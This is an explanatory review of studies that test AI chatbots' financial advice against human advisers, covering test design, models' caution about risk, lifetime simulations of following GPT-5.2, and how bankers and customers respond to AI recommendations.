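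The questions came from those that clients had asked the firm's planning team most often over 45 years, according to InvestmentNews' *AI chatbots were tasked with estate planning queries; here's how they scored* (2025). That is a sensible way to choose them. EncorEstate's chief executive concluded that AI can't account for the nuance of clients' lives. He may be right, but the sample questions in the press, such as whether a trust needs a notary, include no details about a client's life, so the answers can't show whether he is.

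### Twenty-one people in financial trouble

Schlosky, Karadas and Raskie (2024), academics at the University of Illinois, set a more demanding task in *ChatGPT, Help! I Am in Financial Trouble*. They wrote 21 short cases about people with money problems, gave each to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and printed every reply with an assessment instead of a grade. Raskie is a practising financial planner as well as a lecturer.

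Their first case is James, who has $100,000 in the bank and $10,000 of credit-card debt on which he makes only the minimum payments. He ignores his medical bills and contributes too little to his pension to get his employer's full match. ChatGPT gave him six pieces of advice, beginning with an emergency fund and a plan for repaying the card. Each was reasonable on its own, but ChatGPT missed the obvious point that James could pay off the card immediately and still have $90,000. The assessors noticed that his savings already served as an emergency fund, and that ChatGPT had given him no timetable or order of priority.

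Schlosky and Raskie (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Financial Advisor*, repeated the exercise with GPT-4o. They ran each case twice, once as before and once after a paragraph telling the model that it was a competent adviser whose clients praised its priorities, attention to detail and knowledge of tax. With the added paragraph, James got a ranked plan that put the card first. The assessors now objected to the ranking, because planners generally deal with emergency savings, insurance and a budget before debt. That rule is generally sound, but it is odd to apply it to James, who already had the savings according to the earlier paper. Another planner might have given the plan full marks, and a test with one set of assessors cannot reveal such disagreements.

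The repeat also shows how easily a prompt's effect can be mistaken for a difference between models. In one case, a salesman secretly padded his invoices and kept $5 million. Gies College of Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026) reported that the older version had plainly called this illegal, while the newer one said only that it "could be considered embezzlement". In the paper's evaluation, both replies came from GPT-4o, the blunt one in response to a plain prompt and the vague one in response to a prompt asking for a trustworthy and friendly adviser.

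GPT-5 was much more accurate than GPT-4o at the arithmetic. In one case, a couple wants to know how much they can spend each year in retirement and still leave $500,000 to their heirs. The right answer is about $400,245. GPT-4o was wrong by about $228,500 with the plain prompt and by $20,000 with the longer one, while GPT-5 was wrong by $20 and $1 respectively. Schlosky and Raskie tested GPT-5 on only seven cases, chosen because GPT-4o had done poorly on them, and judged its advice otherwise similar in quality to GPT-4o's.

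### Five cases for chatbots and planners

Kiplinger's *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did*, published in July 2026, compared chatbots' answers with a human adviser's, which Investing in the Web, EncorEstate and the Illinois team did not do. The magazine invented five clients, from a 35-year-old who needed a budget to a couple aged 75 planning their estate, and for each printed advice from two chatbots and one certified planner. It judged the chatbots' advice largely solid, with an occasional factual error. For example, ChatGPT said the high threshold for federal estate tax was due to fall, although Congress had made it permanent. The magazine was more critical of the chatbots for rarely asking follow-up questions and missing the human side.

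The case of one of the five clients shows how hard such a comparison is to judge. A couple aged 55 have $400,000 saved, earn $140,000, put 12% of it into retirement accounts and want to stop work at 65. Gemini projected savings of $980,000 at a 7% return, well short of the $1.375 million it estimated they needed, and suggested working a year or two longer. The planner assumed a return of a little over 6% and told them they were on track, although the lower return would leave them with less money, about $950,000 if their contributions stay the same. So the planner and Gemini must have disagreed about how much the couple will need, and Kiplinger doesn't report that either asked them. The magazine found the planner's approach more nimble and empathetic, but if Gemini's target was right, the planner's reassurance was the more dangerous mistake.

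The table below compares the four tests. "Not reported" means that the freely available accounts leave the point out.

| | Vitali | EncorEstate Plans | Schlosky and colleagues | Kiplinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ChatGPT Search; model not reported | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Google AI Mode; models not reported | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini; models not reported |
| Price tier | Not reported | Free | Not reported, but GPT-3.5 ran the free version | Not reported |
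| Prompt | 100 questions, mostly one line | 46 short questions, probably in one batch | 21 cases of about a paragraph | 5 cases of a few sentences |
| Follow-up questions | Not reported | Not reported | None, one reply per case | Chatbots rarely asked; whether anyone answered is not reported |
| Graders knew the source | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Humans answered too | No | No | No | Yes, one planner per case |
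| Who ran it | A broker-review site | A seller of estate-planning software | Three academics, one a practising planner | A personal-finance magazine |

Everyone in the bottom row has some stake in human expertise or in selling an alternative to chatbots. Raskie acknowledged to Levitt (2024), in *Can ChatGPT give good financial advice?*, that his confidence in human advisers might be "self-serving out of self-preservation". Such a stake is a reason to hide from graders which answers came from a chatbot, though it doesn't make their grades wrong. No write-up of the four tests mentions doing this.

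### What a mark scheme misses

Graders using an ordinary mark scheme would hardly notice the faults that bothered Raskie most, which were not factual errors. Money (2025), a personal-finance site, used a typical scheme when five of its staff graded ChatGPT's o3 model and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 questions. An A required a thorough, accurate and precise answer. ChatGPT's reply to James might have earned a B under this scheme, because every item in it is accurate and useful. But a planner reads it as instructions that a man with limited patience will start at the top and probably abandon halfway, so he may never reach the most urgent step if it comes fourth.

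It is just as hard to judge whether advice fits the client when the question doesn't describe one. Money designed its questions so that a chatbot could answer them without personal details, and acknowledged this as a limitation. A scoring scheme can reward fit if the test describes a client. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark built on dialogues between investors and AI advisers, marks an adviser down for giving generic advice, ignoring the client's existing holdings or blaming a client who is upset. It also treats compliance as pass or fail, so a promise of guaranteed returns counts as a failure rather than a deduction of marks.

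Tests can also show whether a chatbot asks questions before giving advice, as an adviser would. Danielle Harrison, a planner in Missouri, told a chatbot that her husband was joining her firm and asked how to structure the business. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026), it confidently replied that she needed to be an S corporation, a form with some tax advantages. Chatbots don't always answer without asking for more information. When Which? asked five tools in 2026 how much it could borrow for a mortgage, all of them asked for a salary, and three also asked about the deposit. Perhaps chatbots ask when a question clearly can't be answered without a number, but answer immediately when a plausible general answer exists.

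A chatbot's advice can be far off if it doesn't ask a client to clarify an answer about risk. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) had seven recent models, including the GPT-6 Luna that free ChatGPT now uses, recommend a share of savings to hold in stocks for 800 real American households. Each household had stated its willingness to take risks in 2007 and again in 2009, and 41% of households in the underlying survey had changed their answer. When only that answer changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. In a scripted test, one clarifying question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client then corrected the answer. The script supplied the question, so the test doesn't show whether the models would have asked it themselves.

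### Real defects or one-shot prompts?

A defender of chatbots can fairly object that planners don't advise on the strength of one paragraph from a stranger either, and that a chatbot limited to one turn can't correct a bad start. Better prompts help. Which? got much better answers when it said that the user was in the UK, and GPT-4o included the tax on gambling winnings once Schlosky and Raskie had told it that it was a tax expert.

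Critics reply that ordinary people write poor prompts, and need advice because they don't know what to mention. A good adviser would raise tax without being asked. Josh Wilson, who ran the 2026 test for Which?, told Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that if his team could get bad answers, anybody could. OpenAI had objected that its own tests, with web search switched on, gave different results. That is a good reason for testers to report the settings they used, but a user with the wrong settings could still get bad answers.

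Some chatbot errors aren't caused by missing information. In its 2025 test, Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance. Neither ChatGPT nor Copilot noticed that the allowance, the amount a British saver can shelter from tax each year, was £20,000. Mind Matters (2025) asked four models about a $999.99 television on a rent-to-own plan at $175.50 a month for a year. The payments come to $2,106, and the site judged all four answers flawed. In the Illinois cases, GPT-5 told a couple who had found $500,000 in their walls to set aside 35–40% for tax, but it also called them smart for having put $450,000 of it into index funds, which left too little to set aside that much.

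*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on how far the prompt, rather than the model, is responsible for bad advice. It had 1,000 American adults write their own requests for advice, then used those requests to simulate lifetimes of following GPT-5.2. Among other faults, the model told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply even when they had savings, relied on rules of thumb, and let portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them. A structured prompt with full financial details made spending steadier and reduced the use of rules of thumb, but it did not improve rebalancing. Better prompts would therefore have fixed only some of the faults.

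Whether a test is sound depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Asking a free chatbot one-line questions shows what happens when people use it that way, as many do, but it is a poor test of whether a chatbot can advise a client because it leaves out most of what advising involves.

### What a fair test needs

None of the tests above does everything that a fair comparison with advisers would require, though most of the pieces exist somewhere among them:

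1. Name the product exactly, with the model, price tier, settings and date, and start each question in a fresh session. Money did nearly all of this, and even turned off ChatGPT's memory.
2. Take the questions from real people, fix them before the test begins, and publish them with the answers and the grades.
3. Give the chatbot a client who can reply. The tester can write a file on each client and reveal a detail only when the chatbot asks for it, so that good questions earn better information.
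4. Put the same cases to several human advisers, with the same file and the same right to ask.
5. Hide the source from the graders. Removing the name is not enough, because bullet points and disclaimers give a chatbot away. Kapadia and colleagues showed one way round this when they kept the facts and recommendation of each piece of advice constant and varied its style and its label separately.
6. Use at least two independent graders and report how often they disagree. Money's were sometimes two full letter grades apart on the same answer.
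7. Agree beforehand on the range of acceptable answers. Seven free chatbots, given the same household, recommended emergency savings of anything from $19,500 to $37,500, according to Quartz (2026). That is about the ratio of three months' expenses to six, and planners commonly recommend both.
8. Mark wrong facts, omissions, order of priority, fit and missing answers separately, and give most weight to mistakes that a client could not undo.
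9. Use enough cases to keep the margin of error small, and vary the client's details as well as repeating the prompt. Repeating an identical prompt moved the advice in the audit by Bakshi and colleagues by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so repetition alone would have made the models look far steadier than they were.
10. Say who paid, and keep the conclusion to the products tested.

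## How does chatbot advice compare with what professionals recommend?

There is no established correct answer for how much of a client's savings to hold in shares, so researchers often compare chatbots' advice with what professionals recommend. When both advise the same clients, the chatbots are often more cautious. It is less clear whether this makes their advice worse, because professionals disagree with each other and have faults of their own.

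### Ten wealthy clients and seven portfolios

Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, asked 190 advisers in Western European private banking to choose one of seven portfolios, from 1 (the safest) to 7 (the riskiest), for each of ten fictional clients. The description of each client covered age, income, wealth, investing experience and lifestyle. The advisers had about 11 years' experience on average and looked after about 39 clients each, more than a third of them worth over $30 million. The researchers then gave the same ten client descriptions to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2 Flash-Lite, 190 times each, once for each adviser.

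One aim was to measure projection, advisers' tendency to recommend what they own themselves. On average, the advisers kept 41% of their own money in shares, and their real clients kept 28%. An adviser who held 31 percentage points more in shares than a similar colleague had clients who held about 5 points more. That doesn't prove projection, since clients who want more risk may choose advisers who take more. The fictional clients rule out this explanation because every adviser advised the same ten. With them, the effect appeared only at the risky end of the scale. For each standard deviation of extra risk in an adviser's own holdings, the odds of recommending portfolio 7 were 49% higher. If a typical adviser would choose it for 4 clients in 100, a colleague whose holdings were one standard deviation riskier would choose it for about 6.

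A model has no portfolio of its own to influence its advice, so one version of the prompt described it as an adviser with the age, career and portfolio of one of the 190 advisers, with an instruction to disregard any bias from this background. Despite this instruction, Gemini recommended riskier portfolios when the adviser in the prompt had riskier holdings. GPT-4o didn't, but the description made it more cautious overall.

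| Who recommended | Average portfolio (1–7) | Standard deviation | Riskiest portfolio chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional advisers | 3.68 | 1.58 | 7 |
| Students | 3.42 | 1.79 | 7 |
| GPT-4o, client details only | 3.50 | 1.31 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, with an adviser's profile | 2.81 | 1.24 | 5 |
| Gemini, client details only | 2.53 | 1.02 | 5 |
| Gemini, with an adviser's profile | 3.02 | 1.14 | 7 |

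Given only the client's details, GPT-4o came 0.19 of a portfolio below the advisers, closer than the summer-school students in the control group. Gemini came 1.15 below. Adding an adviser's profile should have made no difference, but it moved GPT-4o by 0.69, more than three times its original gap from the advisers. How closely GPT-4o's advice matched a private banker's therefore depended on a paragraph unrelated to the client.

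A model and an adviser can also have similar averages but disagree widely about individual clients. If an adviser puts one client in portfolio 2 and another in portfolio 6, and a model puts both in portfolio 4, their averages are identical, but the model has misjudged both clients by the adviser's standard. On an index of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, GPT-4o scored only 0.28 against the individual advisers. Some of that shortfall arises because the 190 advisers disagree with each other, so no model could match them all. Their disagreement also inflates the standard deviation in the table's first row. A model that answers 190 times is more like one adviser giving 190 answers, so its narrower spread doesn't necessarily mean it treats different clients alike.

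### What caution costs

Baeckström and Matkovskyy calculated how much a client would lose by following a cautious recommendation. Under their return assumptions, the advisers' average recommendation earns about 4.27% a year, and each step down the scale of portfolios lowers the return by about 1.07 percentage points. Gemini's recommendation is 1.15 steps lower than the advisers', which reduces the return by about 1.23 points a year. Over 20 years, 100,000 grows to about 230,600 at the advisers' rate and about 181,900 at Gemini's, a difference of nearly 49,000. GPT-4o's smaller gap costs the client about 7,900, but the same model would have cost the client nearly 38,000 with an adviser's profile in the prompt.

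Those figures come from a November 2025 draft. The version published in the *Journal of Corporate Finance* in 2026 tested nine models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most were still more cautious than the advisers, but some newer ones recommended more risk, and one configuration of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall distribution of the advisers' choices. Under the most cautious configuration's recommendations, £100,000 grew to about £189,100 over 20 years, 18% less than the £230,700 under the average human recommendation.

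The figure for the human adviser leaves out the adviser's fee. At a typical 1% a year, the adviser's client ends up with about £190,300, almost the same as the client of the most cautious model. If the fee is above 1.03%, the model's client ends up with more. This comparison is a little unfair to advisers because it counts only their choice of portfolio. One phone call from an adviser may be worth the fee if it stops a client from selling everything in a crash.

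Caution normally makes a portfolio safer, but in this study it surprisingly added very little safety. That result depends heavily on the forecasts of return and volatility. In the draft, one-year volatility falls as the portfolios get riskier, though most investors would expect it to rise with more shares, and the calculation ignores how closely different assets move together. With more conventional forecasts, the models' clients would have given up some return for steadier returns, which some clients would want.

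The advisers answered the survey in late 2019 and early 2020, when interest rates in much of Western Europe were close to zero and safe assets paid almost nothing. The models came years later, after rates had risen, so part of the gap may also reflect a change in what sensible people recommend. The advisers' real clients did not invest very boldly and kept 32% of their money in cash. The £230,700 that a client would have after following the survey answers for 20 years may be more than private-banking clients actually achieve.

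The University of St.Gallen's *Be careful! Financial advice from AI comes with risks* (2025) reports a *PLOS ONE* study which found that AI models reinforced investment biases and increased the risk in private investors' portfolios.

### How much should a stated attitude to risk count?

Before choosing a portfolio, an adviser must judge how much risk the client should take. Hens and Nordlie compared bankers and early chatbots only on this step. Bankers at one Swiss bank scored ten cases from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT-4 and Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, scored each case 16 times. According to the University of Zurich's *Study* (2025), the chatbots' scores did not differ significantly from the bankers' in about half the cases, and the differences had little economic effect. The bankers' scores varied more than the chatbots', even though the bankers all worked for the same bank. The chatbots relied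 on general rules and missed details about particular clients. Later models have a similar weakness.

In a vignette experiment, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, gave professionals and lay people short invented cases whose details varied at random, and asked how much of each investor's portfolio to put into risky assets. Both groups broadly followed portfolio theory, but their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their recommendations. Professionals gave more weight than lay people to the investor's characteristics, but also to their own income and risk aversion.

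In 2026 the same four researchers added a model to the comparison. Bakshi and colleagues report that its advice responded about three times as strongly to the client's declared risk tolerance as human advice did. This seems to contradict the finding that models cluster clients, possibly because Baeckström and Matkovskyy's advisers and models had to infer each client's appetite for risk from the description. Models may react strongly to an explicit statement about risk and weakly to everything else.

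Bakshi and colleagues' own audit fits that explanation. They described each of 100 real households to seven recent models, once with each possible answer, from 0 to 10, to a question about willingness to take risk. The models recommended holding 48 to 72 percentage points more in stocks at 10 than at 0. At 0, two of the models recommended no stocks for any household, regardless of age or wealth. Real households' holdings vary far less with the answer. Judging by those holdings, the same 100 households would have between 26% and 37% in stocks across the whole scale.

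Following the client's answer closely could be a virtue, since rules on suitability require advice to reflect what clients say. The trouble is that people answer inconsistently. In the American panel that Bakshi and colleagues used, answers two years apart had a correlation of 0.47, and facts such as age and wealth predicted 21% of the variation in answers. If changes in the answer are just noise, the weight that an adviser should give to the part of the answer that the facts don't predict is

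(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

If a client's answer is one step bolder than her circumstances suggest, the adviser should treat her as about a third of a step bolder. The models gave the answer much more weight. Five of the seven reacted to it about as strongly as they did when given a note that such answers were very reliable. Their recommendations therefore moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have, assuming that the reaction with the note shows how each model would advise a client whose true attitude was known. The excess is smaller if some people really changed their minds between the two interviews, which is likely because the 2008 financial crisis happened in that time.

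Discounting a client's answer can also override her wishes if she meant what she said. When warned that answers were unreliable, the models raised their average recommended stock allocation for clients who refused all financial risk from 4% to 22%.

Giving models more information doesn't necessarily make their advice more personalized. In Ross and Lo's *One Size Fits None* (2026), web search led all four models to spread money more widely across asset classes, but three of them also gave different clients more similar recommendations. The GPT-5.4 models seemed to converge on a common set of current products.

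Models' advice also varies by chance. Choukhmane and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 each request five times, and the recommended share of stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. Bakshi and colleagues found less variation when they repeated a prompt, probably because they asked for a single number, while Choukhmane and colleagues asked for written advice. Human advisers' recommendations presumably vary too, but researchers can't test this by repeating a request, because the adviser would remember the client.

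### Following GPT-5.2 for life

A single recommendation says little about where a client would end up after decades of advice. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated this in three steps.

First, the researchers collected requests for advice on spending and investing from 1,000 American adults, who wrote an average of 43 words about their situation. Only 34% gave any dollar amount. Second, they built a simulated economy in which people start work at 22 with no savings, pay tax, sometimes lose their jobs, retire at 65 and die by 90. These people can hold bonds, a diversified share fund, individual shares or other risky assets such as crypto and gold.

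The third step combined the first two. Each year, the simulation gave every person a request written by somebody of similar age, income and employment status, with the numbers changed to fit. GPT-5.2 answered, a smaller model turned the answer into dollar amounts, and the simulation drew that year's pay and investment returns. In one example, a 26-year-old earning $68,810 had $24,380 saved. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund, automatic investing and a separate account for fun. The smaller model turned this into $44,378 of spending, $5,400 for bonds and $12,445 for a share fund. At 27, the person asked again with a new salary and new balances.

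The advice was better than what people were doing on basics such as owning shares and saving. A third of the respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, nearly everyone who followed GPT-5.2's advice owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, and virtually all had more than $10,000 by age 30. The proportion of shares it recommended fell after about age 45, as standard theory suggests it should.

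GPT-5.2's advice was weaker on the finer decisions. About 31% of the saving rates it recommended were multiples of 10%, which suggests it used rules of thumb. When people lost their jobs and about half their income, it recommended cutting spending by a similar proportion, even though they had savings. Its advice also tended to cover where to put new savings but leave existing holdings alone, so portfolios drifted. If a rise in the stock market pushed a portfolio from 60% to 70% shares, the share usually stayed near 70%.

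GPT-5.2 also told people to save a great deal. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to next year's spending relative to this year's, which is normally a little below 1. To reproduce GPT-5.2's advice, the researchers needed a factor of 1.034, which makes spending 30 years from now count about 2.7 times as much as spending today. Hardly anybody values future spending that much, but people often save less than they plan to, so a high target might lead them to save about the right amount.

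Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results. All of these results assume people follow the advice every year, which few would.

### What people ask and what the model supplies

People get different advice partly because they ask different questions. Choukhmane and colleagues reran the simulation with requests from one group at a time. Women's requests led to about $60,000 less wealth at age 60 than men's, a gap of 4.1%, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares. Requests from people who had never used AI for financial advice led to about $100,000 less than requests from people who had, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended saving less.

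To find out how much of the gender gap came from the model, the researchers took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. When the label matched the writer's gender, GPT-5.2 recommended an allocation to diversified shares 1.50 percentage points lower for women than for men. The content of the requests accounted for 0.96 points of that gap and the label for the other 0.54, so about a third of it came from the model treating identical requests differently. Labels for race had no clear effect, although a model might still react to subtler signs such as names or dialect.

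The two causes need different remedies. A developer can try to stop a model from reacting to the word "woman", but a better model won't necessarily help somebody who never thinks to ask about shares. A human adviser could raise the subject, but research that Choukhmane and colleagues cite finds gender differences in professional advice too. Those differences arise partly from what clients ask and partly from how advisers respond.

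### Are professionals the right standard?

Professionals know things about clients that written cases leave out, and they are accountable for what they recommend. Their judgement is therefore useful evidence, but a chatbot that agrees with them is not necessarily right. Conflicts of interest, for example, can bias their recommendations. If an adviser earns more from a high-fee fund, a model that recommends a low-fee one will disagree with the adviser and may serve the client better.

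Baeckström and Matkovskyy review earlier studies that found advisers steering clients towards underperforming funds that the advisers held themselves. An adviser who loses money on the same fund as the client probably believes in it, so a duty to act in the client's best interest would not prevent the mistake. Advisers may also tailor their advice less than clients imagine. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which advisers often gave similar portfolios to clients with different profiles.

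The same advice can be right by one standard and wrong by another. More than 98% of GPT-5.2's recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of savings, in line with a rule that many financial advisers use, so a panel of advisers might well approve. Under the economists' model, the advice is a mistake because retirees who follow it spend too little and die with money they could have enjoyed. But the model leaves out any wish to leave money to children, and a retiree who has that wish may be right to follow the advisers' rule.

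Even when everyone agrees on the portfolios, whether a client is right to rely on a chatbot can depend on the adviser's fee. Suppose a client rejects the advice of the most cautious model in the published study and follows the average adviser instead. On the study's figures, she would have about £210,000 after 20 years if the adviser charged 0.5% a year, compared with £189,100 if she had followed the model. If the adviser charged 1.5% a year, she would have about £173,000, which is less than she would have had with the model.

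## Do advisers discount AI advice, and does their judgement improve it?

An adviser who checks an AI's advice before passing it on can catch the model's mistakes, but she may also discard good advice or add new mistakes. In the experiments so far, professionals changed much of what the AI recommended but on average improved it little, if at all. They did better when they had information the model lacked.

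### Experts who ignored people as well as algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), who found algorithm appreciation among lay people, also compared 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government, with 301 people recruited online. Everyone guessed a person's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU by July 2017. They then saw advice attributed either to people or to an algorithm, and could change their answers.

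Lay people gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from human forecasters, less than the 0.30 that the researchers treat as normal. Distrust of algorithms therefore doesn't fully explain their response. The researchers point to a similar result in law, where experienced attorneys estimating a verdict took less advice than law students did.

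Lay people and professionals forecast about equally well with advice from people, but the lay people were more accurate with advice from an algorithm. The researchers conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by ignoring the algorithm's advice. The evidence for this is thin because there were only three forecasts, and a different choice of events could have reversed the result. Scores ran from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.50. The algorithm's advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Brexit, but 1.55 on the cyber question, because it gave a 12% chance to something that happened two days before the deadline. Its average was 0.68, so a professional who copied it every time would have done worse than one who always said 50%.

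Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with financial advisers. In the stock-forecasting study by Hanaki and colleagues, professional analysts gave advice but didn't receive any. The nearest result in banking is from Carter and Hersh, as summarised in *Managers versus Machines* (2022). Most managers at a large bank did not change their beliefs when they saw an algorithm's findings about loan performance. They may have distrusted algorithms, or they may have given little weight to any advice, as the security professionals did.

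### When the client has already asked an AI

Advisers can also encounter AI advice through their clients. Spassova and Palmeira (2026), in *Offended by the algorithm*, ran four experiments in which participants read about a client they had supposedly advised, who had also consulted either an AI or another human adviser. Participants were less motivated to work with the client who had consulted the AI. They also rated that client as less competent and less warm, according to Setionago (2026), in *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships*.

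Each experiment had roughly 180 to 300 participants, but only those in the first had real experience of giving advice. In the other three, ordinary adults imagined working in fields such as travel planning, finance or nutrition. Monash University's *Revealed* describes a scenario in which they had spent an hour planning a client's trip to North America, but the client booked through another agent, human or AI. A few months later, the client returned to book a new trip.

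Neither account gives the size of the effects, so the reluctance might mean being slightly less friendly on the phone or refusing to take the client back. Role-play may also exaggerate the reluctance, because a participant loses no income by turning away an imaginary client. An adviser who earns 1% a year on a real client's savings has a good reason to overlook the insult.

The researchers think advisers are reluctant because they feel insulted. Advisers consider AI far inferior to themselves, so they take offence when a client treats the two as comparable. This doesn't easily explain why the reluctance persisted when the client had used AI only for background information, which hardly treats it as the adviser's equal. Perhaps advisers also think less of people who take such questions to an AI, which would be a separate reason to avoid them.

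Spassova doubts that the reaction will fade as AI improves, because advisers' jobs are at stake and a capable AI may threaten their sense of worth. But this is a different motive from resenting comparison with something inferior. Better AI should offend advisers more if they fear replacement, but less if they resent the comparison. An experiment could separate the two motives by describing the AI as weak to some advisers and strong to others.

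Spassova thinks that, for now, clients do better not to tell their advisers they consulted an AI. Keeping quiet may protect the relationship, but it can make the advice worse. If a chatbot has persuaded a client to stop her pension contributions, her adviser can't correct the mistake without knowing about it.

### Twenty-seven bankers and a loan model

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) followed AI advice from the model through the banker to the customer. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. Such loans can pay more than other fixed-income investments, but the borrower may default.

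The AI in this study was a neural network, not a chatbot. The researchers trained it on about a million past loans to predict default from seven facts, including the size of the loan, its interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation. Its predictions were correct for 73% of loans it had not seen before. Fixed rules turned each predicted chance of default into a risk rating on a seven-level scale and a recommendation to invest or not.

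In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers from two branches each assessed ten loans from a set of 24 with known outcomes. The bankers saw the same seven facts as the model. For each loan they gave a risk rating and a recommendation, then saw the model's risk rating and answered again. The researchers withheld the model's recommendation so that the bankers wouldn't simply accept it. For each banker, the researchers picked one initial and one final recommendation at random and paid €10 for each that was correct.

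After seeing the model's rating, the bankers moved their own ratings towards it, but not all the way. Their final ratings differed from the model's by an average of 0.93 of a level, and their final recommendations differed in 30% of the 270 cases. The bankers never saw the model's recommendation, so the 30% doesn't measure how often they overrode it. A banker might also have accepted the model's risk rating but thought the interest rate too low for that risk.

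The bankers' changes did not improve the advice. The joint recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The researchers conclude that involving a banker did not compromise quality. With only 27 bankers, however, the result is compatible with a loss of up to about 8 points or a gain of up to about 2.

The same figures give a rough idea of how good the bankers' independent judgement was. With only two possible recommendations, either the banker or the model must be right whenever they disagree. If 30 disagreements in every 100 loans lowered accuracy by 3 points, the bankers were right in about 13 or 14 of them and the model in 16 or 17. The bankers would have done about as well by tossing a coin. But the best reason to overrule a model is having information it lacks, and these bankers had none, unlike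 an adviser who has known a client for ten years.

### What the customers followed

For the second stage, the researchers chose ten of the loans and used the joint advice that bankers had given most often for each. This joint advice differed from the model's advice on the risk rating for six loans and on the recommendation for two. Each set of recommendations was right for seven loans, so each must have been right about one of the two loans they disagreed on.

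In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers in the two branches, and the researchers analysed data from 130 of them. Each customer could invest €100 in each loan, and decided once without advice and once with it. At least one customer in ten would receive the actual proceeds of one decision. Some customers received the model's advice and knew it came from an AI. Others received the joint advice and knew a banker had worked with an AI. A third group received the same joint advice, but the researchers presented it as a banker's without mentioning the AI.

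The table shows how much more often customers' final decisions matched one kind of advice than another. "Adjusted" figures account for differences between customers and between loans.

| Comparison | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Joint advice over AI advice, four loans with identical advice | 10.9 (79.2% against 68.3%) |
| Joint over AI, all ten loans, adjusted | 15.5 |
| Joint over AI, riskier loans only, adjusted | 21.3 |
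| Joint over AI, less risky loans only, adjusted | 9.4 (could be chance) |
| Joint advice labelled as human over the same advice labelled as joint, adjusted | 5.4 (could be chance) |

Customers followed the advice more when they knew a banker was involved, although the banker hadn't made it more accurate. Disclosing that the banker had used AI made no clear difference. The advice labelled "human" also came from a banker and AI together, so the experiment can't show how customers would have fared with a banker who worked alone.

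The bank's customers read different descriptions of each adviser, which might explain part of the effect. In 2024 the researchers therefore ran an online version with 100 people and analysed 87 of them. Everyone received identical advice and read that it was right about 70% of the time. Final decisions matched the advice in 71% of cases when a banker was involved and 65% when it came from AI alone, a gap of about 7 points after adjustment. That is less than half the gap in the branches, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the gaps really differ.

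The researchers think customers followed the banker because her involvement reassured them. In the online version, people who were unsure of their own decisions reported more emotional trust when a banker was involved, and people with more emotional trust followed the advice more. Participants didn't expect bankers to be especially accurate, and on average guessed that a banker working alone would be right less than 70% of the time. The researchers found no sign that belief in the adviser's competence explained the effect. But that finding is less certain than the effect itself, because answers to their three questions about competence were so inconsistent that they dropped one question.

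Customers who received the joint advice also earned more. The researchers put the gain at 45%, all of it from the riskier loans, but this probably overstates the gain in euros. They added one to each payoff and analysed the logarithm, which gives very heavy weight to total losses. If a default wiped out the whole €100, avoiding eight defaults in every 100 decisions would produce a 45% gain on this measure but save only about €8 per decision.

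Customers gained because the advice was right more often than not. The researchers warn that a reassuring banker could also lead customers to follow bad advice. Adding a banker to a poor system would then make customers worse off, even if the banker didn't change the advice.

### When overruling a model pays

Studies of lending give a better idea of when professional judgement helps, because lenders eventually find out who repays. At a small-business lender in China, an AI model produces a report on each applicant, then a loan officer interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared the profit on loans officers approved in 2024 with the estimated profit under the AI's recommendations. On average, the officers' decisions lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, although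 they raised it in 52% of cases.

The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that the officers approved. Overruling the AI was part of the officers' job, so this figure doesn't necessarily show extreme distrust. The company had brought them in because the AI was refusing too many people. A regulatory cap on interest rates had made it harder to charge risky borrowers more, and the company's growth was suffering. The study also covers only approved loans, so its results don't reflect any bad loans that the officers stopped.

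The officers did better when their notes recorded things that are hard to put in a database, such as whether a borrower's family would help or why the borrower faced a lawsuit. They did worse when they had personal connections to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at the end of the day on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. They also did worse on complicated applications and in the half-hour before dinner. Complexity and fatigue accounted for 38% of what the analysis could explain, compared with 14% for connections and targets and 10% for knowledge of the borrower. These are correlations, but they suggest that tiredness can harm judgement as much as self-interest can.

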